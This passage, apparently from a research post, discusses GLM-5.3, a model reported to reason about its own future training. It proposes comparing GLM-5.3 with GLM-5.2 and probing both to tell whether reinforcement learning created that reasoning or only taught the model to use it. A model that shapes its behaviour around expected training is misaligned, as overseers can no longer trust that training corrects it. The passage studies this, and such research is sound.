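GLM-5.3 also offers an unusual chance to separate the effects of training from those of size. TMTPost's *实测GLM-5.3* reports that, according to Z.ai, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all its improvements come from later training. That training applied the same recipe as before to a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks. Højmark and Newman think the reasoning about future training probably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive.

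Researchers could test this by giving both models the same tasks and counting how often each reasons this way. They could also feed GLM-5.3's passages to both models and compare how well a probe works on each, as in the transcript test suggested for small models. If the probe works equally well on both but only GLM-5.3 produces the reasoning by itself, the earlier model already represented the idea and the extra training taught the model to use it.
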